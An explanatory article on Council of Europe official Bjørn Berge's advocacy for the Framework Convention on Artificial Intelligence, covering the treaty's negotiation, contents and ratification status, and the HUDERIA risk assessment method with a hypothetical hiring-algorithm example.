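# Bjørn Berge on the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

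## Berge's office and the treaty he spoke for

Bjørn Berge is a Norwegian diplomat who served as Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, from March 2021 until Tanja Gonggrijp of the Netherlands succeeded him on 1 September 2026. During his term, the organisation produced the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention). Its full title also names the three principles it is meant to protect: human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join it agree to keep the use of AI systems consistent with them.

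Berge spoke for the treaty in public from the first meeting of its drafting committee in 2022 to the campaign for signatures and ratifications in 2025. He did not negotiate it and had no vote on it, because of how the Council of Europe works.

### An organisation that works by treaty

Ten states, including Norway, founded the Council of Europe in 1949. It is based in Strasbourg and is separate from the European Union. People often confuse the two, partly because the EU has bodies with similar names, the European Council (its heads of state and government) and the Council of the European Union (its ministers). The EU and the Council of Europe also use the same flag. All 27 EU members belong to the Council of Europe, as do Norway, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Ukraine and other states outside the Union.

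Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that bind its members directly, such as its AI Act of 2024, the Council of Europe drafts treaties that bind only the states that choose to ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state has ratified and which a court in Strasbourg enforces. Some of the treaties also include countries from outside Europe. For example, 56 countries ratified the Council's original privacy convention, ten more than it has members, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group that followed the AI negotiations closely.

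The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, has the power to adopt a treaty. Their deputies in Strasbourg handle its business between the ministers' sessions. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in their own national parliaments, gives an opinion on a draft treaty but cannot block it. It has the final say over who fills the two top posts, Secretary General and Deputy Secretary General. The Secretary General runs the organisation from day to day and answers for its programme and budget. When Gonggrijp won the post of Deputy Secretary General, the Council of Europe (2026) said that the holder helps to manage that work and "acts as deputy when required".

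Berge's listed duties were administrative. According to the Council of Europe's *Biography*, he advised on the Secretary General's reforms and oversaw their implementation, shaped the programme and budget, and oversaw staff policy. The list does not include negotiating treaties, which is a job for governments. They send delegations to a committee that agrees a text, and the Committee of Ministers then adopts it.

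Council of Europe staff helped draft the AI treaty. The negotiating committee's chair and the organisation's secretariat wrote an early version, the "Zero Draft" of January 2023. But the committee noted at the time, as CAIDP records, that the draft did not reflect the final outcome of the negotiations, and the states decided what stayed in the text. When Berge praised the treaty, he was an official presenting his organisation's product. His speeches are good evidence of how the Council of Europe wanted governments to see the treaty, but one has to read the text itself to learn what it requires.

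### A speechwriter in Strasbourg

Berge came to the post with three decades of experience in diplomacy. The Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae* for him begins in the Norwegian foreign service in 1990 and includes postings in Kuala Lumpur, Vienna and Stockholm. Between postings, he wrote speeches for three Norwegian foreign ministers and advised the prime minister's office on international affairs. He has also published books of and about speeches, among them *The Power of Speeches*, a two-volume edition of the Norwegian kings' addresses and, in 2026, a collection of speeches by Ukraine's wartime foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba. His degrees are in international relations. The curriculum vitae lists no post in technology policy and no training in law, although his public statements on AI were largely about a legal text.

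In 2008 and 2009 Berge ran Norway's campaign to get its former prime minister, Thorbjørn Jagland, elected Secretary General. Jagland won, and Berge moved to Strasbourg, where he directed the private office of the Secretary General and the deputy from 2009 to 2017. He then spent four years as secretary to the Committee of Ministers, and was its senior official when the ministers took their first decision on an AI treaty in 2019.

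Under the organisation's founding Statute, the Assembly appoints the deputy on the recommendation of the Committee of Ministers. On 26 January 2021 the Assembly elected Berge by 185 votes to 112 over Leyla Kayacik of Turkey. The Council of Europe's *New Deputy Secretary General* (2021) gives his term as five years from 1 March 2021.

Five years from that date end with February 2026, six months before his successor started, apparently because the organisation began looking for a successor late. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 10 December 2025* (2025), the deputies opened the election procedure that day and set 12 March 2026 as the deadline for candidates, after Berge's five years had ended. Governments put forward five candidates, and the Committee of Ministers interviewed them on 25 March and passed two names to the Assembly on 29 April, according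 to a document that the Council of Europe (2026) sent to the Assembly.

The Assembly voted on 23 June. Gonggrijp, then the Dutch ambassador to the organisation, received 135 votes and Marja Ruotanen-Bourdages of Finland 59, according to the official count (Council of Europe, 2026). The announcement of the result describes Berge as the "outgoing" deputy, who had held the position since March 2021, and the diary on the Council of Europe's *Deputy Secretary General* page has entries for the office as late as 25 June. He appears to have stayed on until the end of August 2026, about six months past his original term, although the announcements do not make the formal basis clear. It is also unclear what he did next, because his curriculum vitae stops at "2021 - 2026".

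### From Helsinki to Vilnius

The treaty took five years from first decision to first signature. In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, meeting in Helsinki, decided to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Later that year it set up a temporary body to do so, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which completed a feasibility study in December 2020.

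The Assembly was pressing for a treaty at the same time. In a 2020 resolution it called for "strong and swift action", arguing that voluntary codes and self-regulation had so far not protected people's rights. The rapporteur, the Italian parliamentarian Deborah Bergamini, warned of mass surveillance and "digital authoritarianism". CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a list of possible elements for a legal framework. It recommended a binding treaty and then dissolved.

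A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over to negotiate the treaty. It first met in Rome and online on 4–6 April 2022, but its instructions became firm only on 30 June. The ministers' deputies then told it to proceed "speedily" with a binding instrument based on general common principles, favourable to innovation and open to non-member states. Much of the treaty's later character comes from that instruction, including the features that Berge advertised and the ones that critics disliked.

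The negotiators were the 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states. Five of the 11 were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part as observers, but their access became a point of dispute. In January 2023 civil society organisations, including CAIDP, learned that they would have no place in the drafting group, where states worked on the wording. CAIDP, an interested party, protested publicly after what it described as more than two years of constructive contributions. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, later credited the treaty's quality to an "open and inclusive approach". Both accounts can be accurate if that openness did not extend to the drafting group.

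The CAI, CAHAI's successor, examined a first draft in September 2022, then released the Zero Draft in January 2023 and a consolidated working draft that July. It was supposed to produce a text by 2023 but finished a few months late, in March 2024. On 20 March the Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Assembly, which gave its opinion in April. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 at their annual session in Strasbourg.

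The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Seven of its member states, none of them in the EU, signed that day (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino and the United Kingdom), as did Israel, the United States and the EU itself. Pejčinović Burić spoke for the organisation in Vilnius. Less than two weeks later, Alain Berset of Switzerland succeeded her as Secretary General, so the campaign for ratification fell mostly to Berset and Berge.

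### What the treaty contains

A framework convention binds its members as fully as any other treaty, although the word "framework" in the title is easy to misread as "non-binding". It differs from other treaties in that it sets goals and principles and leaves each country to choose the laws or other measures that will achieve them. The United Nations used the same form for its 1992 climate convention, and the Council of Europe used it in 1995 for the protection of national minorities. The form is attractive because countries with very different legal systems can join, but two of them can both comply while doing rather different things, and it is harder to show that either has failed.

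The Framework Convention has 36 articles in eight chapters. The first chapter sets out the purpose and scope of the treaty, which covers activities from an AI system's design to its decommissioning that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The chapter also has a rule of proportion, under which a country's measures should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. It contains the exemptions, including one for national security, and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies.

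The treaty then sets out two general obligations. The first is to make sure that activities involving AI are consistent with the human rights obligations a country already has under international and domestic law. This is a modest requirement, since it applies existing rights to a new technology and creates no new ones. The second is to keep AI systems from undermining democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, the independence of judges and access to justice.

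The third chapter sets out seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight, which includes identifying content that AI systems have generated
- accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, for instance through testing in controlled settings under the eye of the authorities

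Most of these are only a sentence or two long in the treaty. A judge or regulator could not do much with them until a national law filled in the details, which is how a framework convention is meant to work.

The chapter on remedies is more concrete. Where an AI system can significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that relied on it, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. Where the context calls for it, people should also be told that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.

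The treaty's single article on risk management requires each country to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, and to repeat this work as circumstances change. Each country must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The treaty itself bans nothing and prescribes no method of assessment. The Council of Europe developed a non-binding method separately, called HUDERIA.

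The countries that join the treaty are largely responsible for enforcing it. Each must have an independent and impartial domestic mechanism to oversee compliance. The countries also meet regularly as the Conference of the Parties, to which they report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems of interpretation, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine anyone. The treaty has no court of its own, though a person in a member state who believes an AI system has violated their rights can still go to the Strasbourg court under the European Convention on Human Rights, after trying the national courts.

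### Signing, ratifying and entry into force

All of this applies only to countries that have both signed and ratified the treaty. A government signs to declare that it supports the text and means to consider joining. A signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the obligations in it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. In most democracies this requires a vote in parliament, and it may take years or never happen. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty in this form.

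The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 10 January, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. The five would then become Parties, with obligations to one another. A signatory that ratified later would have its own three-month wait, and one that never ratified would not become a Party.

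The Council of Europe's member states, the EU and the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty may sign it at any time. Any other country can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if the Committee of Ministers invites it with the unanimous consent of the existing Parties. When the ceremony in Vilnius ended, the treaty had ten signatories but had no Parties yet.

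## How Berge argued for a treaty open to the world

Berge began arguing for the treaty more than two years before the Vilnius ceremony, before it had a text, and his argument changed little after that. He held that AI brings great benefits and serious dangers, and that no country can deal with the dangers alone because the technology crosses borders. He said that human rights law already applies to AI, but that a technology with so many uses also needs its own treaty. He believed the Council of Europe could write one that countries outside Europe would join, because it had done so with the Budapest Convention, its 2001 treaty on cybercrime.

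He rarely went through all of these steps in one speech. He gave the fullest version in Warsaw in November 2024, and elsewhere he used the steps that suited his audience.

### The benefits and the dangers

Berge first spoke about the treaty in Rome on 4 April 2022, at the opening meeting of the drafting committee, almost eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His speech, *High Level Segment*, was vague about what AI might do. He said people worried that technology would take their jobs, their privacy and their "sense of human connection", and that these worries were often reasonable.

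Berge gave a more specific list on 8 October 2023 in Kyoto, at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. His *Internet Governance Forum* remarks mentioned bias, the use of personal data, attacks on election systems, hate speech, disinformation and the question of who is responsible when an AI application fails. He also promised better decisions through big data, "eliminating human error", which fits poorly with the study of biased AI systems he recommended a moment later.

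On 18 November 2024, Berge addressed the *12th edition of the Warsaw Dialogue for Democracy*, a conference on democracy and new technology at the city's university. He said that AI systems used by banks, insurers and recruiters can discriminate against ethnic minorities and LGBTI people. He added that AI in the courts could threaten the "equality of arms", the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case.

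In a speech to parliamentarians in Strasbourg on 9 April 2025, published as *Legal certainty and trust in AI*, Berge described a man in Norway who typed his own name into ChatGPT and read, falsely, that he had killed his two sons and was serving 21 years in prison. He also described a woman whose job application an algorithm rejects because it learned mostly from men, and a migrant whose name or accent a public service chatbot cannot recognise. He credited AI with helping scientists to find antibiotics and farmers to tackle food insecurity. Technology was neither good nor bad in itself, he said, and regulation and innovation were "two sides of the same coin".

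By December 2025 Berge was talking more about deliberate misuse than about biased software. In both of his speeches that month, to standards bodies in Seoul and parliamentarians in London, he cited fraud, online child abuse and deepfake videos of Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. In the Seoul speech, *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, he linked the videos to Moldova's recent parliamentary elections but did not say whether they had changed any votes. He did not support all of his general claims about elections with evidence.

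Berge's London speech, *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE* (2025), had the longest list of dangers. It included surveillance, AI's consumption of electricity from fossil fuels, and deepfakes aimed at women. The gravest danger, which he mentioned in only one sentence, was that people could use AI "to design viruses that could become plagues".

Berge said very little about humans losing control of AI. In Rome he mentioned books, films and television programmes in which innovation ends up "taking control of our lives", and said that "art can sometimes serve as a warning", before turning to jobs and privacy. In London he opened with the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2016 line that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He left out Hawking's warning, made just before that line, that AI might develop a will in conflict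 with ours, and turned to deepfakes. He did say that automated systems should assist people and not replace them, "including our elected representatives". That principle concerns who should make decisions in a democracy and would be of little help with a system that its operators could not stop.

This is perhaps unsurprising, because the Council of Europe works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and most of the dangers he described threaten one of the three. He also told the London audience that "we cannot stop advances in technology", so the only remaining question was how people use it.

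### Why a treaty, when human rights law already applies

Berge usually made his argument about borders in one sentence. In Seoul he said that AI "knows no borders", so states must work together. He had made a similar point in Strasbourg on 13 February 2025, when experts from national capitals met to discuss human rights questions at the United Nations. In his speech there, published as *United Nations exchange of views (human rights questions)*, he said that no organisation, country or company could meet the challenge alone.

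Berge's argument is more convincing for some of the dangers he names than for others. A deepfake made in one country can reach voters in another within minutes, and police there may have no way to pursue whoever made it. But a government can regulate hiring software, or the use of AI in its own courts, without other countries' agreement.

David Fairchild of Canada gave a reason that also covers those domestic cases. He spoke on a panel about the treaty at the next Internet Governance Forum, in Riyadh in December 2024. Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024) reports him saying that most states had no AI legislation, so the talks had "frankly no floor". The negotiators had to create a minimum standard for national laws. On that view, a treaty is useful even where the harm stays inside one country, because it gives governments without AI laws a place to start.

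Berge did not suggest that AI was operating in a legal vacuum. In Warsaw he called the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument", the Strasbourg court's own phrase for a text whose meaning develops with the times, and he went through four of its judgments:

- In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), the court accepted that a news portal could be liable for offensive comments by its readers, and that this did not violate freedom of expression.
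- *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (both 2021) concerned the bulk interception of cross-border communications. The court required safeguards against abuse from one end of the process to the other.
- In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it limited the use of facial recognition to identify protesters. Berge's summary was that any such use must answer a "pressing social need".

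Only the last of these rulings is about AI in the usual sense, but they support his point that judges can apply a 1950 convention to technology its drafters never imagined. He added that the rulings bring national laws closer together, since all member states have to respect them.

Berge argued that another treaty was needed because AI can "breach the rights of millions at the single press of a button" and is spreading into every part of society. The Council of Europe could keep producing separate instruments for separate problems, he said, but it also needed a "transversal" approach, meaning one set of rules for all uses of AI, from a system's design to its retirement.

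Berge could have made more of this point. The Strasbourg court rules only after the harm has happened and the victim has gone through the national courts, which often takes years. It also has no jurisdiction over countries outside the Council of Europe, such as Canada and Japan. The treaty restates much of what member states already owe under the European Convention, so it could add more to the obligations of non-members. Berge's case for a new treaty is therefore strongest for non-members, which were also the hardest countries for him to recruit.

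### The cybercrime treaty as a model

Berge cited the Budapest Convention as evidence that such countries would join. He brought it up at the first meeting in Rome, where he asked the drafters for a framework convention that could likewise serve as "a platform for co-operation". He also called the Budapest Convention the first and only treaty with an international approach to fighting crime. That description is too broad, and he presumably meant cybercrime.

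Berge gave figures for the cybercrime treaty on 9 October 2023, his second day in Kyoto, in his *Opening statement by the DSG at the Opening Session for Stakeholders*. He said that negotiations had begun in 1996, and that by 2023, 68 countries had joined the treaty and more than 100 had drawn on it for their own laws. The treaty, he said, was "born in Europe but it is open to the world". In Warsaw thirteen months later, he said that it had 76 parties and that the Council of Europe had given technical help on cybercrime to 130 countries.

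These figures show that a treaty from Strasbourg can spread well beyond Europe, and that governments may copy its contents without joining. They are less useful for predicting the AI treaty's future, because governments have different reasons for joining the two treaties. Governments in the Budapest Convention help each other pursue criminals and obtain electronic evidence from abroad. The Framework Convention mainly obliges a government to supervise AI at home, and what the government gets in return is less clear.

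Allison Peters, then a US State Department official, said on the Riyadh panel that the Budapest Convention had given governments "a mechanism for shared cooperation", and she expected the AI treaty to let them share best practices in a similar way. Sharing best practices has some value, though probably less to a government than evidence in an ongoing criminal case.

The cybercrime treaty also took time. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, and the United States ratified it only in 2006. The treaty was more than twenty years old when Berge cited 68 and then 76 members.

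He last used the comparison in February 2025, when he told the experts from national capitals that the two treaties were examples of how the Council of Europe had "risen to the occasion". By his speeches that April and December, the AI treaty had several signatories from outside Europe, and he cited those instead.

### From joining the talks to ratifying

Berge's requests changed over time, while his reasons stayed more consistent. In Rome, he hoped that the drafters would work towards a framework convention. Almost three months later, the ministers' deputies gave them firm instructions to write a binding instrument.

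In Kyoto, Berge made "a specific appeal to governments represented here today" to consider joining the negotiations, and said that others could come as observers. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined that week. Joining the talks also had a practical advantage that he did not mention, since non-member states that stayed out cannot sign the treaty before it is in force.

He also told both Kyoto audiences that he hoped the talks would finish by May 2024, which they did. The ministers' deputies approved the draft on 30 April, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, and the ministers adopted it on 17 May. Pejčinović Burić spoke for the organisation at the adoption and at the opening in Vilnius, and Berge appears not to have published a statement on either occasion. The Council of Europe reported that in Vilnius she said she hoped for more signatures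 and for ratifications to follow "quickly".

Ten weeks after the treaty opened for signature, it had 11 signatories and no ratifications. Berge said in Warsaw that he believed the five ratifications it needed would come "very soon", but he gave no reason. He also described the treaty as open to signature and ratification "by any country that shares our aims and values", although countries that had taken no part in the negotiations could not yet sign or ratify it.

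The IGF's programme (2024) listed him as introducing the panel in Riyadh the following month. He probably did not take part, because Digital Watch does not list him among the speakers and its transcript begins with the chair.

In February 2025 he spoke to experts from national capitals about cooperation between the Council of Europe and the United Nations, but did not directly appeal for ratification. He did so on 9 April, at an event Armenia organised during the Parliamentary Assembly's spring session. "Help move the ratification process forward", he told the parliamentarians, whose votes ratification often depends on. The appeal is also in the headline of the Council of Europe's official account, *Parliamentarians can promote responsible AI governance* (2025). Armenia signed the treaty the following January but has not ratified it.

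Three international standards bodies organised the Seoul summit on 2 December 2025, and about 300 senior figures attended, according to the Council of Europe. Berge proposed that the treaty supply the principles and the standards bodies work out the technical detail. He ended by encouraging "all states" to sign and ratify the treaty, though South Korea, the host country, had not taken part in the negotiations and could not have signed it that day.

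Thirteen days later he repeated the appeal at the British Parliament, at a conference that the Council of Europe said was meant partly to build support for the treaty. The United Kingdom had signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but had not ratified it by October 2026.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The number of signatories rose from ten on the first day to 21 in June 2026, when the Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania had signed. The dates below are from the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which in October 2026 listed no signature after Albania's.

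| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | 17 |
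| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | 21 |

Two of Berge's statements about these figures need correcting. In April 2025 he told the parliamentarians that "15 Parties have signed". The number was right, but none of the 15 was a Party, because none had ratified the treaty and it was not in force. This loose usage is common. The Dutch table lists all 21 signatories in a column headed "Party", and the Council of Europe's own page about the treaty lists the EU as a Party. The slip was still unfortunate, because he was asking the parliamentarians for ratification, the step that turns a signatory into a Party.

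In London, Berge correctly counted 17 nations and the EU, but said that they included four non-member states. There were five: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. He did not explain the figure, but it may come from the list he had given in Seoul, where he named all of these except Israel as examples.

Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 46 member states have signed, but that count understates support in Europe. The EU has signed as a body, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. Of the 19 member states outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed.

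Only five of the 11 non-member states that negotiated the treaty have signed it. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Of the four countries that joined the talks during the week of Berge's appeal in Kyoto, only Uruguay has signed.

The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration. Peters said in Riyadh that the priorities behind the signature were bipartisan and would outlast the coming change of government. Almost two years later, the Dutch table still listed the United States as having signed but not ratified. In Seoul, Berge had named the United States first among the non-European signatories.

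The only ratification so far is the EU's. The European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that title, the EU had signed in 2024, and the vote cleared the way for it to ratify. It ratified on 15 May 2026 at the ministers' annual session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), eighteen months after Berge had predicted five ratifications "very soon".

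The treaty still needs four more ratifications, and because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three must come from states that are. If all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, seven months after Berge left office. It would then have taken about as long to enter into force as the Budapest Convention did. But four governments would have to ratify within a month, and none had ratified in the two years after Vilnius.

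## The risk assessment method Berge promoted alongside the treaty

A government or company can use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems, without joining the treaty or waiting for it to enter into force. HUDERIA stands for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment. A team works through steps and questions to find out how an AI system might violate people's rights or weaken courts and democratic institutions, then decides what to do about it.

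### A voluntary method beside a binding duty

HUDERIA began with CAHAI, the committee that recommended a treaty in 2021. One of its working groups asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, for a first proposal. The CAI adopted the general part, the HUDERIA Methodology, on 28 November 2024, twelve weeks after the treaty opened for signature. It adopted the first supporting materials, the HUDERIA Model, on 5 November 2025. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both.

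To meet the treaty's duty to manage risk, Parties can use HUDERIA in full or in part, adapt it, or choose another method. HUDERIA has no legal effect, and the CAI did not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty, so a country could follow it closely and still breach the treaty.

Berge described the methodology accurately from the start. In Kyoto in October 2023, he said that a "stand-alone, non-binding" methodology would follow the treaty and help national authorities to regulate AI. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published more than a year later, uses almost the same words.

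In 2025 the committee added a stronger disclaimer to the Model, stating that HUDERIA has a "facilitative role" but "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". The Council of Europe has been less careful in its publicity. In July 2026 it held a session in Geneva on putting AI principles into practice, and the session description in ITU's *Making AI Safe in the Real World* (2026) presents HUDERIA as a method that "translates those obligations into structured and practical instruments".

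The Council of Europe's accounts of the Model's status also differ. The formal decision, *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records that the ministers' deputies "took note of" it on 25 February 2026. In diplomatic usage, that phrase normally means acknowledging a text without endorsing it. The same day, the Council of Europe announced that the deputies had "approved" the Model.

### A hiring algorithm, step by step

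HUDERIA is for public bodies and companies that develop, buy or run AI systems. They start with what they know about a project, such as its business case and training data, and should finish with a plan that sets out what they will change, who is responsible and how people can complain. The method has four parts, and users may change the order or leave some out.

This example is based on a hiring algorithm that Berge described in April 2025, which had learned mostly from men. He gave no further details and did not mention HUDERIA in that speech, so the company, figures and ratings are hypothetical. Suppose an engineering company receives 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from women. It wants software to choose whom to interview, and the supplier has trained it on the company's past hiring decisions, which mostly favoured men.

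The team starts with the context-based risk analysis (COBRA). They describe the software's purpose, its data and the people it may affect, then look for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. These can come from the setting where the company will use the software, from its design and development, or from how staff will run it. Here, the industry has a history of favouring men, the design relies on unrepresentative data, and busy recruiters may approve the software's choices without checking them.

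The team then maps the possible harms, here mainly to equality, employment and privacy, and makes a first estimate of how severe and likely they are. COBRA ends with triage, when the team decides whether the system needs a fuller assessment and whether it should go ahead. HUDERIA has a list of "zero questions" for this, including whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the data are good enough. The company might find that recruiters with a fixed scoring sheet would do the job at less risk, and stop there. A team whose system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights can end the assessment here, so that the method does not burden low-risk projects.

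The optional stakeholder engagement process involves people the system may affect. The team works out who is most at risk and who has least influence over the design. It also considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice, a step called "positionality reflection". The team then sets objectives, chooses how to consult people, and does so. The company might interview women who have applied before, recruiters and a trade union. It could learn that the software marks applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among women. Deleting each applicant's sex from the data would not fix that, because a career break can act as a proxy for sex.

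In the risk and impact assessment, the team works out in more detail how each harm could occur, then rates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three together make up severity. Suppose the company tests the software on old applications and finds that it selects 30% of the men but only 18% of equally qualified women. At the men's rate, 600 of the 2,000 women would get an interview. The software would select 360, so 240 women a year would miss out.

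| Variable | What the team estimates | Illustrative rating for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | High: a lost chance of a job and an income |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | Medium: about 240 women a year, and more if other employers use the software |
| Reversibility | How far people can get back to where they were | Low once someone else has the job |
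| Probability | How likely the harm is | High: the test has already found a gap |

HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four ratings. A team can use numerical scores, a matrix or its own judgment, so two companies could both follow the method and reach different conclusions about the same software. HUDERIA does suggest giving weight to severe harm that affects few people as well as to milder harm that affects many.

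The mitigation plan ranks responses from best to worst: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The company could avoid the harm by using the software only to schedule interviews. If it still wanted automated selection, it could mitigate the harm by retraining the software on more balanced data, comparing the results for men and women before each hiring round, and having a recruiter read the rejected applications. The company could reconsider women the software had already rejected, to restore their chances, or compensate them if the jobs were gone. Even with the plan, the company would still have to obey any law against discrimination in hiring.

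The team repeats the review for as long as the software is in use. It might do so when the supplier updates the software or the company starts hiring in another country. HUDERIA sets no fixed interval but recommends more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly.

### What the Model adds

The Methodology describes these steps in general terms, and the Model supplies detailed questions and examples for COBRA. It has 34 entries on risk factors. Ten concern the system's setting, 16 its design and development, and eight its operation. The Model also lists 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law. It gives human rights provisions that may apply to each area and matches the areas to sectors such as policing, education and employment.

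Some of this would help the engineering company directly. One of the Model's examples, a screening system in a science and technology industry that repeats past discrimination, is very close to Berge's case. Another entry covers the risk of judging a system by its overall accuracy. If most applicants are men, software can have high overall accuracy even if it is wrong much more often about women.

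The Model is neither a minimum standard nor a collection of best practices, according to its preface. It covers only one of the method's four parts. The CAI, whose mandate ended in 2025, left a successor committee to develop the tools for stakeholder engagement and the guidance on roles and responsibilities in 2026. Much of the toolkit did not exist yet when Berge said in Seoul in December 2025 that the Methodology and Model "form a governance toolkit".

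### The bridge to engineering standards

In the same speech, Berge said that the treaty and the HUDERIA programmes provide "a crucial bridge between human rights and technical standards". He praised the work of the summit's three organisers, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and of two other standards bodies, IEEE (an engineers' association) and NIST (the US government's standards institute). He called their expertise in metrics and benchmarks "indispensable" and said that the Council of Europe's methods "cannot succeed in isolation".

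The two sides need connecting because human rights law forbids discrimination but does not specify what an engineer should measure, and an engineer can measure a system's accuracy without considering whom its errors hurt. Jordi Ascensi Sala, a technologist who represented Andorra on the CAI, made this point in May 2025 at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) reports that he said engineering schools teach students how to build bridges but not the implications of building them.

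HUDERIA gives the engineering company part of what it needs to turn the law into a test. The team would know to compare the software's results for men and women and to look for proxies, but not how large a gap is acceptable or how many applications to test. It also could not obtain a certificate. For these it would need a technical standard or a national law. HUDERIA is meant to be compatible with the work of all five bodies, but it has no table matching its steps to their standards.

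Murielle Popa-Fabre, an AI governance adviser, compared HUDERIA with other methods on the same panel. According to the machine-made transcript in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), she said that NIST's framework also examines risks in context, but that HUDERIA examines more closely how developers build a system and how organisations deploy it. She also preferred HUDERIA's direct engagement with affected people to the G7's voluntary code, under which companies publish public reports. Neither Popa-Fabre nor Ascensi Sala is an independent judge of HUDERIA, because both became trainers at the HUDERIA Academy the following month.

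She also described China's rules, which include numerical thresholds that HUDERIA lacks. For example, a system must give acceptable answers to 90% of 1,000 test questions before release. A developer can check a system against that threshold, although its usefulness depends on how "acceptable" is defined. Berge's claim is fair if a bridge means a shared vocabulary and a common list of questions, but an engineer cannot use HUDERIA to determine whether a finished system is good enough.

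### Training and pilots

In London two weeks after the Seoul summit, Berge said that the Council of Europe had launched the HUDERIA Academy "last year" to provide "training, tools and practical governance" for legislatures and public authorities. He seems to have got the date wrong, since the CAI's final meeting report, the Council of Europe's *14th Plenary Meeting* (2025), dates the Academy to 16–18 June 2025. About 90 people from justice ministries, data protection authorities, ombudsperson institutions, security services and parliaments attended in Strasbourg. The organisers reported positive initial feedback and said that several delegations were learning about the method for the first time.

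The report also describes two pilots. In September 2025, participants at a workshop in Bucharest practised on a cybercrime scenario. Ukraine's digital ministry tried HUDERIA in its "sandbox" for AI and blockchain start-ups, where officials work with companies as they develop their products. The Ukrainian delegation said the sandbox showed regulators what problems companies faced, which helped them make policy.

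These events show that officials have learned the method and that at least one government has tried it with real companies, but not that it changes decisions. The report mentions the outcomes of the sandbox without describing them, and it gives no example of a developer who altered or abandoned a system because of an assessment. A record of what teams planned before an assessment and what they built after it would be more useful evidence.

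Governments have given the method some political support. In December 2025, EU officials prepared a decision for member governments to endorse the Model, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025). But a government can endorse a non-binding text without using it. The Council of Europe's internal oversight office had begun evaluating all the organisation's work on AI, including its effectiveness.

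### The case against a voluntary method

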